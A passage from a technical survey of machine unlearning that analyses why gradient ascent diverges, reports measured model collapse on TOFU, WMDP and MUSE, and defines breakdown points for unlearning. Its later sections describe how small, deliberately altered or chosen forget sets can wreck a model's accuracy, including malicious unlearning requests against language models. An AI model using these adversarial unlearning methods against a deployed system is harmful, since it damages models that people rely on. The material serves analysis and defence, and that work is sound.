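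Stopping at a fixed level of forget error works better in one respect, because the exact threshold makes little difference if the aim is very high error. The speech-recognition experiments in *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) end when the model gets 75 per cent of the words in the forget set wrong. The error typically stays fairly flat for the first epochs (passes through the data) and then jumps, often from below 60 to above 80 per cent within one epoch. But if the aim is to match the reference's error and that lies within the jump, a developer who checks the model once per epoch will probably miss it.

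Early stopping answers part of the objection. The lack of a minimum does not necessarily ruin a short run, and when the forget examples have little in common with the other examples, the first steps of ascent go in roughly the right direction. But without a minimum, the result depends on the step size and the number of steps, and setting them well requires information about the reference that the forget loss does not contain.

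Georgiev and colleagues supply that information directly. They predict what a retrained model would output on each example, then train the original model to match the predictions by minimising a squared difference. All the weights are positive again, the objective cannot fall below zero, and training for longer rarely does harm. The predictions require a lot of computation, since the most accurate version learns them from thousands of models, each trained on a different subset of the data. An approximation based on influence functions needs less computation and gave worse results, but it still beat the ascent methods in their tests. These tests used image classifiers with few classes. Language models choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens, and Georgiev and colleagues expect that extending the method directly to them would require a very large amount of computation.

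## The loss, the gradient and the accumulated movement: what exactly is unbounded

An objective with no minimum allows a model to drift, but it doesn't determine how fast the model drifts or which part of it grows. Researchers who call gradient ascent "unbounded" may mean any of four quantities: the loss, the gradient on the model's output scores, the gradient on its parameters, or the total distance the model moves. Of these, only the gradient on the output scores always has an upper limit.

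### Four quantities

The loss on a token, $-\log p$, grows without limit as the probability $p$ of the correct token approaches zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of how honest unlearned models are when answering questions, points out that a model can lower $p$ either by reducing the score of the correct token or by increasing the scores of other tokens.

These scores are the *logits*. A language model computes one logit $z_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_v=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. If $y$ is the correct token, the gradient of the loss on the logits is

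$$\nabla_z(-\log p_y)=p-e_y,$$

where $p$ now stands for the whole list of probabilities and $e_y$ is the *one-hot label*, a list with 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. The entry for the correct token is $-(1-p_y)$. The other entries are the probabilities of the wrong tokens, which add up to $1-p_y$. The length of the gradient therefore lies between $1-p_y$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$, and it can never exceed $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

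For a memorised token with probability 0.9, the gradient with respect to the logits has a length between 0.10 and 0.14. For a token with probability one in a million, the length is between 1 and 1.41. The gradient therefore starts small, grows as the model forgets the token, and then levels off. Huber's score function has the same shape, while the biweight's falls back to zero.

An ascent step of size $\eta$ on the logits themselves lowers the correct token's logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and raises each wrong token's logit by $\eta p_v$, so the most probable wrong token gains the most. Suppose the correct token's probability is almost zero and two wrong tokens share the rest, 0.6 to 0.4. With $\eta=0.5$, one step raises their logits by 0.3 and 0.2, and the more probable token's share rises from 0.600 to 0.624. Further steps widen the gap until one wrong token $j$ has nearly all the probability.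 The gradient is then close to $e_j-e_y$, and its length is close to its maximum, $\sqrt2$.

Gu and colleagues found this sort of concentration in real models. They examined versions of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, trained with several ascent-based methods to unlearn the biology part of WMDP. The logits for the first token of an answer were heavily concentrated on a few tokens, some of them rare or irrelevant. When a multiple-choice question had a fifth option, "I don't know", these models chose it very often, and about as often after the researchers replaced its text with a remark about the weather in California.

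The gradient on the parameters is the gradient on the logits multiplied by the model's internal features. In the last layer, the logits are $z=Wh$, where $h$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute from the text and $W$ is a matrix of weights. The gradient on $W$ is $(p-e_y)h^\top$, whose length is the length of $p-e_y$ times the length of $h$. A step of size $\eta$ on $W$ then changes the logits by $\eta\,\|h\|^2(p-e_y)$. If $h$ has length 10, a step of size 0.5 can lower the correct token's logit by up to 50. In earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the weights of all later layers. These weights change during unlearning, so the parameter gradient has no fixed limit.

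The total movement is the sum of all the steps. Once the probability of the correct token is below one half, every step on the logits lowers that token's logit by at least $\eta/2$, so $T$ more steps lower it by at least $\eta T/2$. The gradient with respect to the logits is bounded, but it does not shrink to zero, so the movement grows for as long as the run continues.

### A model with one parameter

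The smallest example is a logistic model with one forget example and a single parameter, the logit $z$ itself. The probability of the right label is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. We start at $p=0.9$, where $z=\log 9\approx2.2$, and use a step size of 0.5. Plain ascent updates the logit by

$$z\leftarrow z-0.5\,(1-p).$$

For comparison, we also multiply each step by $p$, which is a simple redescending weight: $z\leftarrow z-0.5\,p\,(1-p)$.

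| Steps | Plain ascent: logit | Plain ascent: $p$ | Weighted by $p$: logit | Weighted by $p$: $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 25 | −1.1 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 50 | −13.2 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | −2.0 | 0.11 |
| 100 | −38.2 | $2\times10^{-17}$ | −3.4 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | −488.2 | $10^{-212}$ | −6.2 | 0.002 |

The two runs start with similar steps, 0.05 without the weight and 0.045 with it. They separate after the probability falls below one half, when plain ascent approaches its maximum step of 0.5 while the weighted steps steadily shrink.

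The weight slows the drift but does not stop it. The weighted objective still has no minimum, and after nearly half a million steps the logit would reach twice its final value in the table.

The weight also makes it easier to stop at the right time. Suppose the retrained reference gives this example a probability of 0.1, and we accept anything between 0.05 and 0.2. Plain ascent is inside that range for 4 steps, from the 26th to the 29th, while the weighted run stays there for about 36 steps.

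Capping the size of the gradient slows the drift by a factor of about ten but doesn't stop it. If we cap the gradient at 0.1, its starting value, every step is exactly 0.05 and the logit still reaches −47.8 after 1,000 steps. Huber's estimate does well with a bounded, constant pull because the other data points pull back. Bounded influence protects an estimate only when good data can counteract the pull, and pure ascent leaves the good data out.

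### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version of this contrast. They consider a logistic model with $d$ parameters and two labels, and run gradient descent on either the plain ascent loss or their own replacement, called NPO, whose weight on an example shrinks as the model forgets it. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- There are at most as many forget examples as parameters, $n\le d$, and their input vectors are linearly independent.
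- The initial parameters are bounded, and the lengths of the inputs lie between two positive constants.
- The inputs are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of any two different inputs is at most a constant divided by $n$.
- For NPO, the step size is at most 1.

The theorem covers a setting with no retain set and measures distance by the length of the vector of logit changes on the forget examples. After $t$ steps of plain ascent, this length lies between two constant multiples of $\eta t/\sqrt n$. For NPO, it lies between two expressions of the form $C\sqrt n\,\log(1+C'\eta t/n)$. Zhang and colleagues call the first divergence linear and the second exponentially slower.

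Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the proof can treat the examples almost separately. Each example's logit changes by between half and one and a half times the amount that example would cause alone, so each example behaves much like the one-parameter model. Under plain ascent, the push on each example is proportional to $1-p$, which starts above some positive constant and only increases, so the movement is at least a fixed amount per step.

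Under NPO, the push shrinks exponentially with the distance $u$ that the logit has already fallen. In continuous time this gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=c\,e^{-\beta u},\qquad u(t)=\frac1\beta\log(1+\beta c\,t),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\beta$ is a setting of the loss that controls how quickly the weight fades. The proof encloses the real, discrete steps between two curves of this form.

The factor of $n$ comes from averaging the loss over the forget set. Each example's logit moves by on the order of $\eta t/n$, so a larger forget set slows the drift of each example, but the drift still grows linearly in $t$.

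The theorem covers only the forget examples, so it cannot show that retained abilities suffer. Zhang and colleagues test this in a simulation with 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples, training only the weights on 128 fixed random features of the inputs. In the main setting, the two sets are centred on opposite sides of the origin. Under plain ascent, predictions on the forget set came very close to those of a retrained model within 1,200 steps, while predictions on the retain set kept moving away from the retrained model's. Adding a retain term did not prevent this drift. The team had chosen step sizes for the ascent methods that kept training stable for the full 2,000 steps.

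A slower rate does not guarantee that a real model will remain usable either. Gu and colleagues tested a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO and found that it had completely lost its ability to follow instructions.

### When the internal features also change

In a logistic model the inputs are fixed, but a neural network computes its own features, and ascent can change those as well. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, analyse plain ascent in feedforward networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. They first show that if the cross-entropy loss goes to infinity, so do the logits. This is because the loss is at most the largest gap between a wrong token's logit and the correct one's, plus the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. With 50,000 tokens, that logarithm is 10.8, so a loss of 1,000 requires a gap of at least 989.

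The main theorem then distinguishes two cases. If the features entering the last layer remain bounded, the weights of that layer must go to infinity, because the logits are the product of the two. Otherwise, the gradient on the last layer's weights becomes arbitrarily large along some sequence of steps, because it is the product of the features and $p-e_y$, and $p-e_y$ does not shrink to zero under ascent. Another theorem extends the instability to earlier layers.

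The result assumes that the logits diverge and shows what else must then diverge. Unlike the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, it gives no rate.

The rate can be much faster than linear when more than one layer changes, as a small modification of the one-parameter model shows. Let the logit be a product of two parameters, $z=ab$. An ascent step is now

$$a\leftarrow a-\eta(1-p)\,b,\qquad b\leftarrow b-\eta(1-p)\,a.$$

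The parameters now start at $a=2$ and $b\approx1.1$, so $p$ is again 0.9, and the step size is still 0.5. The logit is −8.5 after 10 steps, −43 after 12 and about −488 after 15. The one-parameter model needs 1,000 steps to reach that last value. Each parameter multiplies the gradient on the other, so as either one grows in magnitude, the other changes faster. By the end, both gradients grow by half at every step, even though the gradient on the logit never exceeds 1.

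This matters in practice because many unlearning runs use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to them. The two-parameter model has the same product form. Garg and colleagues ran gradient difference with LoRA on TOFU's 10 per cent task for 1,000 iterations, using the small model Phi-1.5. The gradients in the feedforward layers grew exponentially and reached about $10^5$. With adapters that pass the matrix product through a bounded function, the gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. Garg and colleagues attribute the growth to ascent on cross-entropy. Judging by the two-parameter model, the product form may have added to it.

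### What the theory leaves open for transformers

Language models are transformers, which alternate feedforward layers with attention layers that combine information from different positions in the text. Garg and colleagues restrict only the feedforward layers, and their theorems don't cover attention. They justify this choice with experiments in which the weights and gradients of the feedforward layers grew far more than those of the attention layers. This is reasonable evidence for the models they tried, but it doesn't rule out problems in the attention layers under other settings.

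Many transformers, including the Llama models, rescale their internal features to a standard size just before the last layer, which may work against divergence. The scale factors and the last layer can still grow if they are trainable. If a LoRA run leaves both frozen, the logits and the loss are bounded, so the assumption of the main theorem fails. Even then, the weights in earlier layers may still grow, and the bound on the loss may be too high to protect the model.

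The assumption of nearly perpendicular inputs is also doubtful for text. TOFU's answers share a format, grammar and much of their vocabulary, so a step on one answer will usually affect the others. When the steps point the same way, the logits should fall faster than the theorem predicts.

Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem for plain gradient descent, but their language-model experiments use AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant therefore has almost no effect on the steps. If a weight gradually shrinks all the gradients together, AdamW undoes part of the shrinkage, because the average adapts to the smaller gradients. The logarithmic rate therefore probably does not carry over exactly to AdamW. The same division also reduces some of the damage that a huge gradient would do in a single step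 of plain ascent, but it does not prevent repeated steps in the same direction.

### The measured collapse

Zhang and colleagues tracked collapse over time on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. On the 1 per cent task, which has 40 forget examples, they evaluated the model after every gradient step and averaged the results over five random seeds. Forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. Each step used 32 examples, so by then the model had gone through the forget set at most about five times. Adding a retain term, as gradient difference does, did not delay the peak, which also came at the sixth step.

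The learning rate rose during the first pass through the data and then fell linearly for most of the run. The model still collapsed, despite the smaller steps.

In the 5 and 10 per cent tasks, forget quality under both methods peaked below 0.05, Zhang and colleagues' threshold for meaningful forgetting, and then fell by many orders of magnitude. They evaluated checkpoints one epoch apart, and none was a good place to stop. They also report that the best stopping time varied from case to case, with no pattern they could find.

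They also measured the accumulated movement, as the divergence between the original and unlearned models' predictions on the forget set. In the 10 per cent task, this divergence grew explosively under plain ascent and gradient difference but levelled off at a moderate value under the NPO methods.

The run of plain ascent in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that reduced model utility to zero used a newer model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. The paper also measures how far the logits moved, using the *margin*, which is the correct token's log-probability minus that of the strongest wrong token. This equals the difference between their logits. At the position in each answer where the model is least certain, the average margin was about −4 for the retrained reference and about 71 lower, or about −75, for the model after plain ascent. At a margin of −75, the strongest wrong token is about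 $10^{32}$ times as probable as the correct one.

In a separate run in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, the loss on the retain set rose into the hundreds within roughly ten steps, although the objective included no retain examples. Both results need some caution, because the utility figure comes from only one of the five starting models in that comparison, and the retain-loss run started from a model already unlearned with another method. They still agree with the older results, so the switch to a newer family of models did not remove the problem.

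Results from other benchmarks show that the damage varies. In the table, the results for plain ascent come from Garg and colleagues, who collected most of them from earlier work, and the results for gradient difference come from Gu and colleagues. TDEC, the Training Data Extraction Challenge, tests whether someone can extract memorised text from a model. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Method | Model and forget data | Ability | Before | After |
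|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | Phi-1.5, TOFU 10% | Model utility | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Plain ascent | Llama-2-7B, MUSE news | Retained knowledge | 55.2 | 0.0 |
| Plain ascent | GPT-Neo-1.3B, TDEC | Reasoning | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Gradient difference | Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology | Following instructions | 99% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology | MMLU | 58.5 | 42.6 |

The TDEC result is an exception. Plain ascent reduced the measure of extractable text from 67.6 to 1.9 and left reasoning almost untouched. But the dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 8.5, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 11.5 to 15.8. Such runs may have stopped earlier, which would be compatible with the theory, because a bounded push needs time to produce a large movement.

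The last two rows describe the same model. On MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives about 25 per cent, the model kept roughly half of its advantage over guessing. When it had to write its own answers in a test of world knowledge, it got only 53 questions right, compared with 1,591 before unlearning. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rank the correct option above the others, which it can still do when an irrelevant token has by far the highest logit. Such benchmarks can therefore make a collapse look like a moderate loss.

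Gu and colleagues also tried gradient difference on a second model, with eight billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell by a similar amount, from 63.8 to 46.2, but it still followed instructions 89.8 per cent of the time.

One case in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* does not fit an explanation based only on runaway logits for the forget set. After gradient-difference unlearning on TOFU's 10 per cent task, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had an average margin on the forget set only about 0.5 below that of the retrained reference, so by this measure it had forgotten almost exactly as much as it should. Yet its answers about real authors and general facts hardly overlapped with the correct ones, scoring at most 0.09 out of 1. Averages can hide extreme values at single tokens, but a model can evidently lose its general abilities while its margin on a typical forget example is close to the retrained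 model's.

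## Breakdown: how few forget examples can ruin a model

One bad number can ruin a mean, but it takes three bad numbers out of five to ruin a median. We can similarly ask how many forget examples it takes for an unlearning method to ruin a model, if someone picks the examples to do as much harm as possible.

### Defining breakdown for unlearning

The classical breakdown point suits estimates that can move without limit, but accuracy always lies between 0 and 100 per cent. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) mentions a definition that also works for bounded statistics, in which a statistic breaks down when bad data can push it to the boundary of its possible values. For accuracy that boundary is zero, but a classifier becomes useless long before its accuracy falls that far.

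In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) instead fix the amount of damage, $\eta$, and measure the smallest share of a sample that an adversary must change to move an estimate by at least that much. As $\eta$ goes to infinity, this measure becomes the classical breakdown point. In the earlier example of the numbers 8 to 12, with Huber's estimate and $k=3$, the most harmful single change is to move the 8 far to the right, which raises the estimate from 10 to 11.25. Moving the 9 as well raises it to 13, and moving a third number can shift it without limit. The threshold breakdown point is one fifth for a shift of 1, two fifths for a shift of 2 and three fifths for a shift of 5. For the mean, it is one fifth for a shift of any size.

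*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) defines a similar measure for ordinary training, called the "breakdown number". It is the smallest number of points someone must add to a dataset to spoil an estimator's statistical performance.

For unlearning, let $w$ be the original model, $U(w,S_F)$ the model after unlearning the forget set $S_F$, and $A$ a measure of retained performance. The *unlearning breakdown point* at level $a$ is the size of the smallest forget set that pushes performance below $a$:

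$$k^*(a)=\min\{\,|S_F| : A(U(w,S_F))<a\,\}.$$

This definition adapts the ones used in statistics and is not standard. The value it gives depends on the method's settings, such as the step size, and on which examples the adversary may use. The developer may accept only examples that were in the training set, or may accept any example without checking.

### Deletion capacity

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest published measure for unlearning. The measure applies to *certified* unlearning methods, which have a proof that the result is statistically close to retraining. Under the paper's definition, the method must produce nearly the same distribution over models whether it deletes the forget set from the original model or deletes nothing from a model retrained without that set.

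The *deletion capacity* is the largest number $m$ of training examples that such a method can delete, whichever examples they are, while keeping the expected test loss within 0.01 of the best possible value. Writing $w_S$ for the model trained on the sample $S$ and $\mathcal L$ for the test loss, we have

$$m^*=\max\Big\{m:\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{S_F\subseteq S,\ |S_F|\le m}\mathcal L\big(U(w_S,S_F)\big)-\mathcal L^*\Big]\le0.01\Big\}.$$

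A later paper, *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023), replaces the 0.01 with any chosen error level $\alpha$.

Even exact deletion has a limited capacity. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of estimating the mean of zeros and ones that are equally likely, with squared loss. An adversary can drag the estimate down by requesting the deletion of ones only. If exactly half of 1,000 numbers are ones, then after $m$ such deletions the mean is $(500-m)/(1{,}000-m)$. The excess loss is the squared distance from 0.5, so it passes 0.01 at the 167th deletion, when the mean falls below 0.4. The loss rises even though each deletion is exact, because the remaining data are no longer representative. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no certified method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data, even with access to all the remaining examples.

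Deleting far fewer points can change a conclusion that depends on them. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) showed that removing less than 1 per cent of the sample could reverse some results from prominent economics studies.

| Measure | What the adversary does | What counts as failure | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical breakdown point | Replaces data before fitting | The estimate moves without limit | Estimators |
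| Threshold breakdown point | Replaces data before fitting | The estimate moves by a set amount | Estimators |
| Deletion capacity | Picks training examples to delete | Expected test loss is too high | Certified unlearning |
| Unlearning breakdown point | Picks forget examples | Retained performance is too low | Any unlearning method |

Gradient ascent on a neural network has an unlearning breakdown point, and experiments on image classifiers put an upper limit on it. Gradient ascent has no deletion capacity, because it has no certificate.

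### Ten images out of 50,000

In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on classifiers for two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They first chose settings that worked for ordinary unlearning requests. After the CIFAR-10 model unlearned 10 to 100 randomly chosen images, it still averaged 98 to 99 per cent accuracy on the retain set, and its accuracy on the forget set was close to that on test images.

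They then submitted forget sets of the same sizes, five for each size, made of training images slightly altered to harm the model. The table gives the drop in retain accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary request.

| Images in forget set | CIFAR-10, ascent: worst (mean) | ImageNet, ascent: worst (mean) | CIFAR-10, gradient difference: worst | ImageNet, gradient difference: worst |
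|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7 (90.7) | 70.6 (32.0) | 91.9 | 94.0 |
| 20 | 95.1 (93.2) | 96.4 (79.6) | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| 50 | 94.4 (91.9) | 96.8 (94.8) | 93.5 | 96.6 |
| 100 | 95.5 (92.4) | 96.9 (96.7) | 89.3 | 96.7 |

Ten altered images, equivalent to 0.02 per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, reduced the model's accuracy to below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. A model that had only lost its knowledge would still score about 10 per cent, so this one was systematically wrong. The retain term of gradient difference gave almost no protection, and neither did a different retain term that penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on the retain set.

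These are worst cases, and most assume an adversary with full access to the model. When the adversary had access only to the model's losses, the worst drop on CIFAR-10 was 42 points for 10 images and 15 points for 100.

The altered images were never in the training set, so the retrained reference is just the original model, and the right response to such a request is to change nothing. A developer could enforce this by checking requests against stored data, but the checks that Huang and colleagues tried either missed subtle alterations or rejected legitimate copies that image compression had changed slightly. They also considered unlearning the closest stored image instead, so that only real training images are used.

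That blocks the first route, but an adversary can still choose which genuine images to submit. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random selections of ten CIFAR-10 training images. The worst selection raised the retain error to 30.9 per cent, against 3.8 per cent for a normal one. So if breakdown means accuracy below 70 per cent, the unlearning breakdown point is at most ten genuine images under these settings. It may be lower, since there are about $10^{40}$ ways to choose ten images from 50,000 and a search would probably find worse selections.

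Under gradient ascent, genuine images were most dangerous when the forget set was small. This is probably because the forget loss is an average, so one extreme image has a tenth of the weight in a set of ten but only a hundredth in a set of 100. Huang and colleagues found that under exact retraining, the model instead became slightly more vulnerable as the forget set grew, as expected when the only harm comes from missing data.

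### One bad step or many small ones

The collapses on TOFU came from repeated steps in the same direction, whereas the damage to these image classifiers came from a single step. Huang and colleagues passed through the forget set once, in batches of 128, and every forget set in the table fitted into one batch. The loss therefore could not grow over successive steps, and there was no earlier checkpoint at which to stop. Whether the objective has a minimum hardly matters, since one long step can jump past it.

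Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, use a simple formula for the effect of one ascent step. To first order, the loss on the retain set changes by

$$\Delta L_R\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,g_R\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is now the step size again, and $g_F$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the average forget and retain losses. If a model fits its retain set almost perfectly, $g_R$ is close to zero and the formula predicts very little damage. A drop of 90 points therefore suggests that the step was so long that curvature took over. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac12\eta^2\,g_F^\top H_R\,g_F$, where $H_R$ is the Hessian of the retain loss, and it grows with the square of the step.

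The small retain gradient also suggests why the retain terms failed. Before the first update, gradient difference adds a retain gradient that is nearly zero, and the penalty on departing from the original predictions adds a gradient of exactly zero, because the model has not yet changed. A single step of either method is therefore almost the same as a step of plain ascent. Consistent with this, forget sets that Huang and colleagues designed against one of the three methods lowered accuracy by 91 to 94 points under the other two.

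A small logistic model shows how much damage one ascent step can do. Let the parameters be $(3,-0.5)$, the step size 0.5, and all labels 1. The model predicts the label of a retain example with input $(1,1)$ with probability 0.92. This probability stays at 0.92 after one ascent step on a forget example with input $(1,0)$, which the model has learned and predicts with probability 0.95. If we instead take the step on a forget example with input $(1,10)$, which the model predicts with probability only 0.12, the retain example's probability falls to 0.09. The second step is nearly 190 times as long as the first, partly because the input is ten times as long and partly because the loss gradient with respect to the logit has magnitude 0.88 instead of 0.05.

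NPO would not have helped, because its first step is the same as that of plain ascent. Its weight depends on how far an example's probability has fallen since unlearning began, so the weight is 1 at the start. This is an inference from the form of the loss, since Huang and colleagues did not test NPO. A weight based on the current probability could help with examples the model already predicts badly. In the small model, multiplying the step by 0.12 leaves the retain example at 0.87. A cap on each example's gradient would also shorten the step.

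So a method can resist runaway ascent and still have a very low breakdown point. Smaller steps would reduce the damage from a single bad batch, but Huang and colleagues had set the step size so that one step was enough for ordinary requests. Smaller steps would mean taking more of them, and runaway ascent could become a problem again.

### Language models

Huang and colleagues left language models to later research, which has so far focused on other questions. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies malicious requests that aim to change both a model's reasoning and its final answer, and states that no earlier work had examined malicious unlearning requests against language models. A 2025 review, *SoK*, already mentions research that used poisoned unlearning data to lower a model's utility. Neither paper gives the smallest number of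 forget examples that can ruin a language model.

The best evidence on harmful forget sets in language models comes from an experiment without an adversary. Kim and colleagues point out that people who ask for their personal data to be removed can't see what a model has memorised, so they may list facts that it never learned. They tested the effect of this with 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The model had learned ten question-answer pairs about each author, and one request covered five of them per author, or 100 pairs. A second request added 100 pairs that the model had never seen, about the same authors.

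After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the average probability of the correct answer had changed as follows:

| Answers | Before | Request with learned facts only | Request with unknown facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned, same authors, not in the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors (retain set) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

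Adding the unknown facts barely improved forgetting but damaged the retain set much more. The gap between the retained and forgotten answers also shrank from 0.35 to 0.12, so much of the apparent forgetting under the second request was probably a general decline in the model's performance.

Kim and colleagues computed the inner product in their formula at every step and found it far larger for the unknown facts than for the learned ones. They attribute this to the gradient on an unknown fact having no specific memory to act on, so that it overlaps with what the model uses for everything else. A second reason comes from the gradient on the logits. An unknown answer has a low probability from the start, so under ascent this gradient is nearly at full strength immediately, whereas for a memorised answer it starts out weak.

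The damage built up gradually, unlike in the image experiments. After 12 steps, the retain probability was still 0.98 or higher under both requests, and it fell below one half only around step 36 of the second request. The harm was also milder than a full collapse. On questions about real authors, the wording of the model's answers still overlapped well with that of the correct ones, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.89 before unlearning.

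Other flaws in a forget set seem less dangerous. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that unlearning stayed effective when the forget data were incomplete, rewritten or watermarked, but it warns that an adversary could exploit this tolerance. The result differs from that of Kim and colleagues, perhaps because the model still knows a fact that has been rewritten.

A deployed model would also receive many unlearning requests, each of which might be harmless alone. *SoK* reports that the loss of utility is often much more than 3 per cent per request. Even at 3 per cent, 20 successive requests would leave only 54 per cent of the original utility. *FIT to Forget* (2026) also describes a rapid decline when a developer reapplies a method for each new request. For such a system, the breakdown point should include all the examples unlearned so far.

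One response is to stop accepting forget sets from users. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the user names only the person or thing to forget, and the provider works out what the model has learned about it. Kim and colleagues also build the forget set by questioning the model. Both approaches make it harder to submit altered or unknown examples, though a user could still name a target whose removal does unusual harm.

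### When unlearning costs more than retraining

Certified methods can avoid this kind of damage by training on the retain set until the model is close to the retrained reference, but an atypical forget example can still make them slow. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines two deletion capacities. The first limits the error, as Sekhari and colleagues do, and the second limits the computing time.

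In one simple method, the developer starts from the original model, runs gradient descent on the retain set until the model is close enough to the minimum, and adds a little random noise to hide the remaining difference. The time this takes depends on the distance between the original model and the retrained one.

When the forget examples come from the same distribution as the rest, that distance is small and the results are good. For strongly convex losses (defined below) whose gradients are bounded apart from a shared penalty term, the method can delete on the order of $n\sqrt\alpha$ examples at error level $\alpha$, a fraction of the data that doesn't depend on the number of parameters $d$. The earlier method of Sekhari and colleagues could delete only about $n/d^{1/4}$ examples, or roughly one in 32 for a model with a million parameters, ignoring constants.

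A single atypical example can make unlearning slower than retraining. Allouah and colleagues prove that for some loss functions, one forget example can put the original model at any chosen distance from the retrained one. The proof only needs an estimator that is as sensitive to outliers as the mean. For example, if a dataset contains the whole numbers from 8 to 12, including 1,000 as well moves the mean from 10 to 175. Suppose each step of gradient descent halves the distance to the correct mean, and we stop within 0.01 of it. Retraining from 0 takes 10 steps, but unlearning the outlier from 175 takes 15. If the outlier is a billion, unlearning takes 34. (For a mean we could subtract the outlier directly, but most models have no such shortcut.) The final answer is correct in each case, but unlearning no longer saves time, which was the reason for not retraining.

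The proposed remedy changes the original training. At each step, the developer computes a gradient for every example. For each parameter separately, the developer discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. This average is a *trimmed mean*, a standard robust estimate. In the example with $f=1$, training discards the 8 and the 1,000 and settles at 10.5, the average of the other four numbers. Unlearning then starts only 0.5 from the right answer and takes 6 steps, however extreme the outlier is.

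With this change, Allouah and colleagues prove that the developer can again delete a constant fraction of the data, even if an adversary chose the forget examples before training. The unlearning time now depends on how well a single model can fit the retain set, and no longer on how extreme the forget examples are. In a synthetic regression with 1,000 examples, unlearning after ordinary training could take ten times as long as unlearning after robust training.

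The proof assumes that the loss on every example is *strongly convex* and *smooth*, which means that its curvature in every direction lies between two positive constants, $\mu$ and $L$. The number of forget examples must satisfy

$$f\le n\cdot\min\left\{\frac13,\ \frac{12\mu}{5(L-\mu)}\right\}.$$

Up to 27 per cent of the data can be removed if the largest curvature is 10 times the smallest, but only 2.4 per cent if it is 100 times the smallest. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's assumption, because their loss is flat in many directions and curves downwards in some, so the theorem is at most suggestive for language models.

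The developer must also choose $f$ before training, so the method can't be used on models that already exist. Trimming could also prevent the model from properly learning facts that appear in only a few examples, because the gradients of those examples may be among the extreme values that training discards.

### Forget sets that resist forgetting

An adversary may also want a forget set whose influence remains after unlearning, rather than one that makes the model collapse. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched CIFAR-10 for the sets of training images that are hardest to forget, which they called *worst-case forget sets*. These sets ranged from 1 to 20 per cent of the data.

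Removing the worst-case forget sets did not harm a model retrained from scratch. Its accuracy on the retain set was at least 99.95 per cent at every forget-set size, and its test accuracy was slightly better than after removing random images. But the retrained model classified every image in the worst-case sets correctly, although it had never seen them, whereas it got 5 to 6 per cent wrong with random forget sets. A test for whether an image had been in the training data gave the wrong answer for nearly all the worst-case images.

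Fan and colleagues found that these sets consist largely of typical images, which the model can still classify because similar images remain in the training data. In a collection of celebrity photographs where most people with blond hair are women, the set for a hair-colour classifier contained many blonde women. Forgetting fails here only in the sense that the model's behaviour does not change. The model should still classify these images correctly, because the retrained reference model does too.

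Fan and colleagues found that approximate unlearning methods responded differently to forget sets of 10 per cent. SCRUB, which raises the forget loss while training on the retain set, kept 98.7 per cent retain accuracy on the worst-case set. On random sets it averaged 88.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so some of those runs must have failed badly. The sets that are hardest to forget are therefore not the ones most likely to cause collapse.

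On the worst-case forget sets, retain accuracy fell to 81.4 per cent for boundary expanding and 78.3 per cent for boundary shrinking, two methods that assign wrong labels to the forget images. On random sets, the figures were 98.8 and 94.3 per cent. These methods make the model misclassify typical images, and many retain images look much the same. But two other relabelling methods kept retain accuracy above 99.9 per cent on the same kind of forget set, so wrong labels alone do not determine how far retain accuracy falls.

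## Which examples damage retained abilities: leverage and influence-based weights

Two forget examples with the same loss can damage retained abilities by very different amounts. A developer who wants to protect those abilities by weighting the examples needs to know what causes the difference.

### The effect of one ascent step

Suppose gradient ascent takes a step of size $\eta$ on a single forget example $i$, whose loss has gradient $g_i$. The weights move by $\eta g_i$, so for a short step the retain loss changes by the inner product of this movement with its own gradient, $g_R$:

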